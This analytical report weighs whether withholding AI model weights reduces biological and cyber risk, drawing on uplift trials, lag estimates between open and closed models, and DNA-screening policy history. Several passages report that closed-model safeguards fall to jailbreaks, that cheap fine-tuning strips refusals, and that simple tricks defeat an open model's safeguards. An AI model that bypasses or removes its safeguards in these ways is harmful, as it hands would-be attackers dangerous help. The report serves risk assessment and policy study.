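There is some evidence that the safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 skilled attackers given ten tries could still get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. This is called jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model complies. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, the models complied with either 17 or 42 percent of requests, depending only on the reason the user gave. The Combating Terrorism Center describes the safety training of closed models as shallow and uneven.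 Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, and in one case a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning removed a commercial model's refusals.

A closed model can be made to give harmful answers, but getting them is harder than with a stripped model run at home. If the ten tries were independent, a success rate of one half would mean about a 7 percent chance for each try, or roughly 15 tries per answer. Someone working towards a weapon would need many answers over weeks or months, and the developer could examine every failed attempt. In practice attackers do better than this, because a trick that works once will often work again until the developer notices and repairs the filter. The developer can also stop selling fine-tuning. A stripped open-weight model answers every question on the first try, and nobody else sees the exchange.

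Withholding weights helps most when the developer monitors use closely and responds quickly, which outsiders can seldom check. A company that keeps poor records or ignores warnings gains little from controlling its model, and fixing a filter doesn't undo what a user has already learned.

Filtering also gives developers an alternative to publishing or withholding the whole model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a related technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small, removable part of the weights during training. The developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to approved researchers through a monitored service. Most users would get nearly all the benefits of an open release. Whether the public version continued to lack that knowledge would depend on how much it cost to train it on the missing biology, and on whether anyone who did so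 shared the result.

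## How much does an open-weight model add to biological risk?

Nobody can recall a published model, but this matters only if the model would help someone cause serious harm. The largest harm at issue is an epidemic, because a contagious agent can keep killing people far from where it was released.

One of the few attempts to quantify this risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. When asked to assume that an AI model could match the best of several expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts gave a median of 1.5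 percent.

An increase of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by 100,000 deaths (the minimum in the question), comes to 1,200 expected deaths a year. For an epidemic that killed 10 million people, it would come to 120,000. Multiplying a median guess in this way is crude, and nobody has a track record of predicting AI-assisted epidemics. But if the experts are even roughly right, a small change in the probability is enough to weigh against the benefits of publishing a model.

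Most of the experts thought AI would reach these levels between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, had found that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The experts' condition for a fivefold increase in risk was met much sooner than most of them expected. This doesn't show that the risk rose fivefold, since a model may do very well on a written test without enabling many people to do anything new.

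### Adding to what?

The survey was about AI in general, but a developer has to decide about one model. The model's marginal risk is the chance of harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the chance if it doesn't. The chance without publication is the baseline, which includes the risk from everything people can already use.

In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and a US national security commission both assessed models by comparing them with the internet alone. That baseline is now too low for a new release, because capable models are already free to download and many answer dangerous questions without tampering. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models, and even the open-weight model with the highest refusal rate refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous biological topics.

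Each open-weight release that adds risk permanently raises the baseline with which the next model is compared, because nobody can recall the weights. Suppose that existing tools put the yearly chance of a major epidemic at 0.50 percent, and that a new open-weight model would raise it to 0.55 percent. The developer can fairly call this increase small. Once it publishes the model, the baseline is 0.55 percent, and the next developer can say the same about a slightly better model. After ten such releases, each adding 0.05 percentage points, the yearly chance has doubled to 1 percent.

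Marginal risk is still a sensible measure for a single release decision, since withholding a model that is no better than the published ones protects nobody, but it is a poor measure for a policy that many developers will follow. CFG criticises developers for judging releases against a "moving target" under their own internal frameworks, with no outside oversight.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies that favour open release, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" while urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

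### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is probably the most thorough public attempt by a developer to measure marginal risk before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

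They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further on biology problems, some collected from experts, and taught it to search the web while it worked. They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

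On OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, though often only slightly. On further tests run with SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI released the model.

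Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they gave special training to gpt-oss but not to its open-weight rivals. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because o3 had matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. OpenAI had still judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average across SecureBio's tests, which included the troubleshooting test. So by August 2025, a well-funded group could probably have modified a freely downloadable model to perform close to the level that the surveyed experts associated with a 1.5 percent yearly risk. Gpt-oss added little risk partly because other open-weight models were already nearly as good.

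Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. The ones RAND tested came close to frontier models, but Guerra's account of the study gives no scores, so it is hard to tell whether they were level or slightly behind. The Next Web reports that SaferAI's tests found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new closed models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. SaferAI's result suggests that open-weight models have since caught up with those 2025 models. If so, the same doubt now applies to models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

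### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written tests. The main exception is Active Site's randomised trial of 153 novices, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks that together represent the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the latest models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). These models, which included o3, ran without their usual safety filters.

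The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6 percent), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Most forecasters had expected AI to help much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

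| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median prediction, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |

The trial is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

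They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggested that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances. Other results also hinted at a benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, and 69 percent of them kept a culture of cells growing, compared with 55 percent of the internet group.

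Even the upper end of that interval applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues say their result should not serve as a worst-case estimate, noting that newer systems specialised for biology make fewer errors and that people are getting better at using AI. The trial also compared AI with the internet, so it doesn't measure how much risk one more open-weight model adds beyond the models people already have.

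In some ways the participants had an easier job than an attacker would. The organisers gave them an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work for only four hours a day and were not allowed to study at home or ask other people for help, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year on the work. It is difficult to say which differences matter more. The trial clearly doesn't test the materials-first claim that a lack of supplies would stop someone whom a model had taught to do the work, because every participant had the supplies.

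### Can a model explain what usually takes practice?

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If the need for tacit knowledge is a large barrier, a novice with perfect written instructions will still fail, and publishing a model that writes such instructions adds little risk.

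Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people exaggerate the barrier, since models can describe in words the main things a person needs to succeed at a technical project. They cite a Norwegian terrorist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three 2024 models about work relevant to biological weapons, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

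The terrorist's example shows that such a person can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed. Making an explosive also doesn't involve keeping anything alive. The conversations show that models can write good instructions, but most people in Active Site's trial didn't finish even though they had newer models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

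But some of the trial's results support Brent and McKelvey. Experts had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because it relies heavily on tacit skill, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials. Better models could correct such mistakes without teaching anyone manual skills, so the low completion rate is weaker evidence for a lasting tacit barrier than it first appears. Participants may also have missed some of the available help, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

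One of the three models Brent and McKelvey assessed was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. If they are right that it could already guide someone to a weapon, the baseline risk has been high since 2024, and a later model adds risk only by being more reliable, easier to use or able to help with something new. Someone who thinks the 2024 models were harmless therefore has more reason to worry about the first dangerous open-weight model.

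### People who already know some biology

A trial of novices may miss the users who matter most, those with training. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which could explain why AI has helped professional researchers more than it helped the novices in their trial. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most had ten participants or fewer.

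Skilled people need less help from a model, but they start much closer to success. Suppose, for illustration, that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 and raises a trained group's chance from 10 to 12 percent. The novice's chance rises more in relative terms, but the trained group's 2-percentage-point increase equals the combined increase for 200 novices. Novices are far more numerous, so the total added risk depends on how many novices and trained groups would actually try, which nobody knows.

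AI may also be starting to do some of the specialist's work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents (models that can operate software) on choosing and running biological design tools. The agents could manage the first steps, which could let people with less expertise use these tools. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that the agents could design anything dangerous, and they called for direct tests of that.

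Developers have so far disclosed more about attempted misuse than about uplift. The cases Anthropic found among Claude's users show that the concern isn't hypothetical, but not how much further those users got than they would have with other tools.

The type of user also affects which controls are likely to work. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or expertise. It considers a well-funded group or a state much harder to stop, and thinks raising the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught would do more to deter one. If open-weight models mainly help skilled groups, supply rules may offer less protection than they would against novices.

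### What the forecasts imply about screening

The laboratory results changed forecasts only slightly. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the trial, and 65 responded. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so they don't measure weapons risk alone.

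If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with newer models and only 5 percent without them, the forecasters' median forecast would be 0.7 percent. They didn't expect this result soon, and predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

Relying heavily on any of these numbers would be unwise. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or lower and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold difference. Experts have also underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. Another trial with current models would probably be more useful than another survey.

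The earlier survey is still useful for judging how much protection people expect from DNA screening, a central question in this dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. Their median forecast of the chance of an epidemic in 2028 was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent, close to the original 0.3, if major economies required screening of DNA customers and orders and frontier models had strong safeguards. The experts thus expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

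That combined figure doesn't show how much of the protection comes from screening. If each measure removed the same share of the added risk and worked independently, either one alone would leave the yearly chance at about 0.6 percent, or twice the baseline. The real split could be much less even. A materials-first advocate would expect screening to provide most of the protection.

But the safeguards in this scenario included protection against jailbreaking and a requirement that frontier models stay closed. The 0.4 percent forecast therefore assumes that developers do not publish frontier weights, so it can't be used to show that publishing them would be safe once screening is mandatory.

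## How much time does withholding weights buy?

Several companies already publish the weights of models close to the frontier. Withholding a model therefore keeps its abilities out of general circulation only until someone else publishes an equally good one. Measured by tests of general ability and hacking, that delay was mostly between two and seven months in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a figure for biology.

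### How do researchers measure the lag?

The simplest method is to look backwards from each open-weight release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

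The release-day lag is a minimum. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach a range of lower scores, some of which closed models had passed much earlier. Nobody knows which score corresponds to useful help with a weapon, so the wait for that ability could be longer than the release-day lag.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

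The estimated lag depends on how Edwards and Emberson defined "clearly better". Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain, so they recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

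Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a large difference of this kind in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On a well-known public set of programming problems, the Chinese model scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On an unpublished test that CAISI had written, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The private test may just be harder, but anyone who saw only the public scores would think the two models were nearly equal.

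The estimated lag can depend heavily on the choice of test. Raschka estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and finds that the same model took more than a year to match GPT-4. High scores also don't guarantee usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement when it came out. They think more highly of the open-weight models of summer 2026.

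Averages are also a poor guide to how long it takes to match a sudden jump. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2, and nobody could tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open-weight model would reach 60. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by early November, about five months after Fable 5's release.

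### Hacking is the best-measured danger

Governments have tested open-weight models most thoroughly on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used 70 short tasks and a smaller set of long simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have been catching up.

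AISI admits that it didn't try very hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

Later work gives similar numbers. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, a Lyptus Research study measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human. Open models were about 5.7 months behind. The length of task that models can complete has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

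| Measured by | Open-weight models | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
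| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |

A model can be close behind on one kind of test and far behind on another. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking.

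### What is known about biology?

The best available evidence comes from the tests OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's updated R1 did about as well, and that version of R1 came out only six weeks after o3. Taken at face value, these results would mean that open models lag closed ones by much less in biology than in hacking.

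The measured lag between open and closed models probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The best models of both kinds scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a test can't show which model is ahead when they all get nearly the same score. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests are no longer informative for this reason. Recent gains have been mostly on the difficult tasks, which researchers also think are the ones that bear on real risks. Open-weight models could, for example, be six weeks behind on the easy questions and a year behind on the hard ones.

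SecureBio now publishes biology scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, which is most of the data needed to calculate a lag. A fair comparison would also have to account for refusals, because a refusal can look like a lack of knowledge. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but it didn't check whether the answers were right.

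Catching up in biology could take developers more or less time than catching up in hacking. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM models, says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved its hacking by training it on longer and more varied tasks. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program worked, so a developer can let a model practise over and over. Finding out whether advice about growing a virus works takes a laboratory and days or weeks, so a developer trying to catch up can't automate that practice as easily. However, biology depends more on published knowledge, and every developer can train on the same papers.

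### How much of the lag does withholding cause?

The time a developer gains by withholding a model is the gap between when an equally capable open-weight model would appear if it published and when one would appear if it didn't. If the company with the best model published, that model would be available the same day. For example, if Anthropic posted the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the lag between the best closed and open-weight models would drop to zero that day, however far behind everyone else was. So the leader's decision to withhold delays open-weight access by the whole lag, provided no other company at the same level publishes.

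Withholding weights delays open access for less time when the company is already behind, because the delay lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, but it may still help. No other open-weight model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so Moonshot made that level of ability freely available at least 29 days earlier than it would otherwise have been.

The observed lag can also differ from the delay that withholding causes over a longer period. If the best weights were published, competitors could start from them and would probably produce later models sooner too. None of the estimates above include the benefit of avoiding this speedup.

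Very few companies determine when an equivalent open-weight model appears. In late 2026 the leading ones are Chinese: Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, with Alibaba and Xiaomi close behind. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Two days later, Raschka found that it was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese companies had released no open weights, and no European model was better than Ergo, the lag would have been nearly six months instead of three. Before Ergo came out, it would have been even longer.

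These companies have their own reasons to publish. Z.ai argues that small security teams and programmers working on free software should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed developers controlling them. It also has a commercial motive. Its earlier model, GLM-5.2, attracted Western programmers because it approached the leading American models at a much lower price. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed on the stock market in January 2026 to about $65 billion by July. Amazon rents out the computers that people need to run large models, so it can make money from a model it gives away.

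Companies that release open weights can stop when their circumstances change. Meta published the largest Llama model in 2024 but kept Muse Spark closed when it launched in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Google has not added to its open Gemma series since April. If the Chinese government used its proposed export rules to stop Moonshot and Z.ai from posting weights, the lag could double even if closed developers changed nothing.

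### Learning from a closed model's answers

Withholding weights doesn't prevent distillation, because competitors can still ask a closed model questions and train their own models on its answers. The answers are most useful when they include the strong model's reasoning, since the weaker model can then learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek showed how well this works with its own models in January 2025, when it trained several small ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and published the results.

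In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Tom's Hardware says several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Even if Anthropic's count is right, it doesn't show how far behind the three companies would have been without Claude's answers.

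Many closed developers now show users only a summary of the model's reasoning or the final answer, which limits what a competitor can get through distillation. Distillation may also teach ordinary skills better than rare ones. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 fell far behind its American rivals on the hardest hacking tests. For biology, filters could make distillation harder still. If a closed model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a competitor can't collect thousands of explanations to train on. But the competitor could still copy the model's general skill at scientific reasoning and combine it with published papers.

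A developer that wants to delay the spread of an ability therefore has to consider who can use the model, as well as who can download it. Restricting both should delay the spread longer than withholding the weights alone, but it takes the model away from ordinary users, who would have benefited from a filtered public service.

### Leaks and theft

Someone could also publish a closed model's weights without the developer's permission. The documented cases all involve models well below the frontier. Besides the leak of Meta's first LLaMA, the clearest case is from January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's customers posted a compressed copy of a 70-billion-parameter model that Mistral had shared privately. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and described the model as old. It was less capable than GPT-4, which had been released ten months earlier. In October 2022, hackers broke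 into NovelAI, and copies of its image generator soon circulated online.

There appears to be no public case of anyone leaking or stealing the weights of a leading closed language model. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in March 2024 with taking confidential files, but the files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The lack of known cases is good evidence that there have been no public leaks, because people would notice a frontier model on a torrent site. It is much weaker evidence against espionage, because a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

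The most detailed public assessment is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware, and ranked attackers in five groups from amateurs to the most capable states. They thought companies could defend themselves against ordinary criminals with existing measures, but that protection against the top group did not yet exist and would take years of work and help from governments. When Anthropic announced stronger security for its models in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups but did not claim to stop the most sophisticated states.

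One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier hardware example takes up about 1,000 GB. Copying it at one megabyte a second would take a thief more than 11 days, which would give security staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

Theft of a model by a state would affect biological risk very differently from theft by criminals. A state could use the model in its own weapons programme, but a state with such a programme already has scientists and money. It would also gain little by sharing the model. Criminals might sell the model or post it online, which would end the delay for everyone. States are the hardest attackers for developers to stop, but they are probably less likely than criminals to put a model in the hands of a lone terrorist.

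### Are a few months worth having?

Supporters of open release often argue that a four-month delay is trivial when a published model lasts forever, and that defenders won't accomplish much before an open-weight equivalent arrives. Critics often reply that the delay comes when people know least about a new ability, and that four months of testing and preparation can prevent a lot of harm.

Hacking offers an example of a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after Anthropic's announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong capabilities. They also reported that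 simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions were useful and that its competitor is dangerous, but their comparison looks roughly right. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57 percent on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3, although CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently. GLM-5.2 had scored 21 percent in CAISI's assessment of 8 July, about five weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

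Attackers can also exploit a known flaw until the fix reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which GLM-5.3 took public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and, for roughly $1,000 each, turned them into working attacks on six releases. A software company can still send a repair to millions of machines in days, but there is no equivalent for a human population that lacks immunity to a virus.

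The timing of Active Site's laboratory trial supports the sceptics. OpenAI released gpt-oss about six months before the researchers reported how much o3 and its contemporaries had helped beginners. If a developer withholds a model's weights to wait for such evidence, open models with a four-month lag will usually catch up before it arrives.

But developers can get other evidence much faster. Written tests take days, and a developer can begin a laboratory trial before launch because it has the finished model before the public does. It can also watch how people use a closed model in its first few months and warn DNA suppliers about what those users try. Once an equivalent open-weight model is available, the developer will no longer be able to see much of that activity. The lag is therefore most valuable to a developer that has planned how to use it, since keeping the weights private and changing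 nothing else gains little beyond the delay.

Settling the argument would first require measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. Someone would need to test every important new model, open and closed, on the same difficult, unpublished questions, with refusals removed and equal effort made to get good answers. If open-weight models were six weeks behind, the sceptics would have a strong case. A lag of a year would leave time for a complete laboratory trial and some changes to screening. It would also help to know what biosecurity organisations did during past delays. A list of improvements comparable to the 10,000 vulnerabilities would be better evidence than any argument about what those organisations could do.

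It may soon be clearer how much the lag depends on closed developers' choices. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and American restrictions on overseas computing took effect in November. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as a result, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made. If the lag is still three months in mid-2027, Chinese developers probably needed Claude's answers and the overseas chips less than people thought. If it grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible, because they came only weeks apart.

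## How fast have biological supply rules been tightened?

Governments can tighten rules on biological supplies after a model's weights are released, but in the United States this has usually taken years. Scientists built a virus from DNA fragments bought from a supplier in 2002, but the first federal screening policy with independent checks and serious penalties, NSTM-6, didn't come out until 5 November 2026 and won't be in full force until October 2027. The duties in an earlier version had applied for only nine days when a new president ordered its replacement. By comparison, withholding a model's weights gained roughly two to seven months in 2026.

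### From a mail-order virus to voluntary guidance

A team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook assembled poliovirus from commercial DNA and a published genetic sequence, and it paralysed or killed the mice they injected. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that specialists weren't surprised, because researchers had made infectious DNA copies of polio two decades earlier. But the Stony Brook team could get its DNA from a supplier, while the earlier researchers had started with real poliovirus. Eckard Wimmer, one of the Stony Brook scientists, said he meant the work as a warning.

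A few companies acted before the government did. After the attacks of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech began testing software that compared customers' orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every supplier should screen every order, and that a central office should look for customers who spread suspicious orders among several companies. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* used an invented company name to order a small piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. The piece was harmless, but the article showed that many suppliers weren't checking orders. Seven companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on common practices. It depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

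In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended requiring scientists with government funding to buy DNA from companies that screen. NSTM-6 now requires essentially this. If the government keeps to its timetable, it will have taken almost 21 years to put the recommendation fully into practice.

Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it would be easier to change than a law. The working group that began drafting the guidance in June 2007 thought that agencies could update it as the science progressed. It also would not require the government to set up a regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argued that regulations are slow to write and hard to modify when technology moves quickly.

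The industry moved faster than the government at this stage. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper automatic check with no human reviewer. Critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and the two companies dropped the idea by September. By 19 November two rival consortia had adopted very similar protocols that both required an expert to review suspicious orders. One of the consortia, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), still sets the main industry standard. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its draft eight days later. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), took another ten and a half months, although it records only 22 responses to the draft.

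Voluntary guidance was not as easy to update as hoped. HHS did not finish revising the 2010 guidance until October 2023. The White House started a review in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published their horsepox work, but officials let it lapse after a few meetings. They started again in August 2020 by asking the public 25 questions, and published a draft in April 2022.

This delay left known weaknesses in place. At a meeting in January 2010, scientists had criticised the draft guidance's 200-letter threshold. The final version asked companies to check every double-stranded DNA order, but asked only that their checks be able to detect dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more. In 2023, HHS cut the threshold to 50 letters and extended the guidance to RNA, single-stranded DNA and harmful sequences from organisms that aren't on any official list.

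### Faster by executive order

The pace increased when President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order required the White House science office to write a screening framework and funding agencies to make compliance a condition of their grants. The office published the framework six months later, on 29 April 2024, and its requirements took effect on 26 April 2025.

The framework was quick to write partly because it drew on the 2023 guidance and left hard questions for later. It let suppliers declare that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to design tests, but according to Epstein and colleagues, neither had done so by January 2025, when President Trump withdrew Biden's order.

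There was already reason to doubt whether suppliers could vouch for their own screening. In May 2024 Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which someone could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected to well-known laboratories at MIT. That is a reasonable complaint about the customer checks, but it doesn't show that the companies would have recognized the sequences.

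| Change | Started | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First federal guidance, voluntary | June 2007 | 12 October 2010 | 3 years 4 months |
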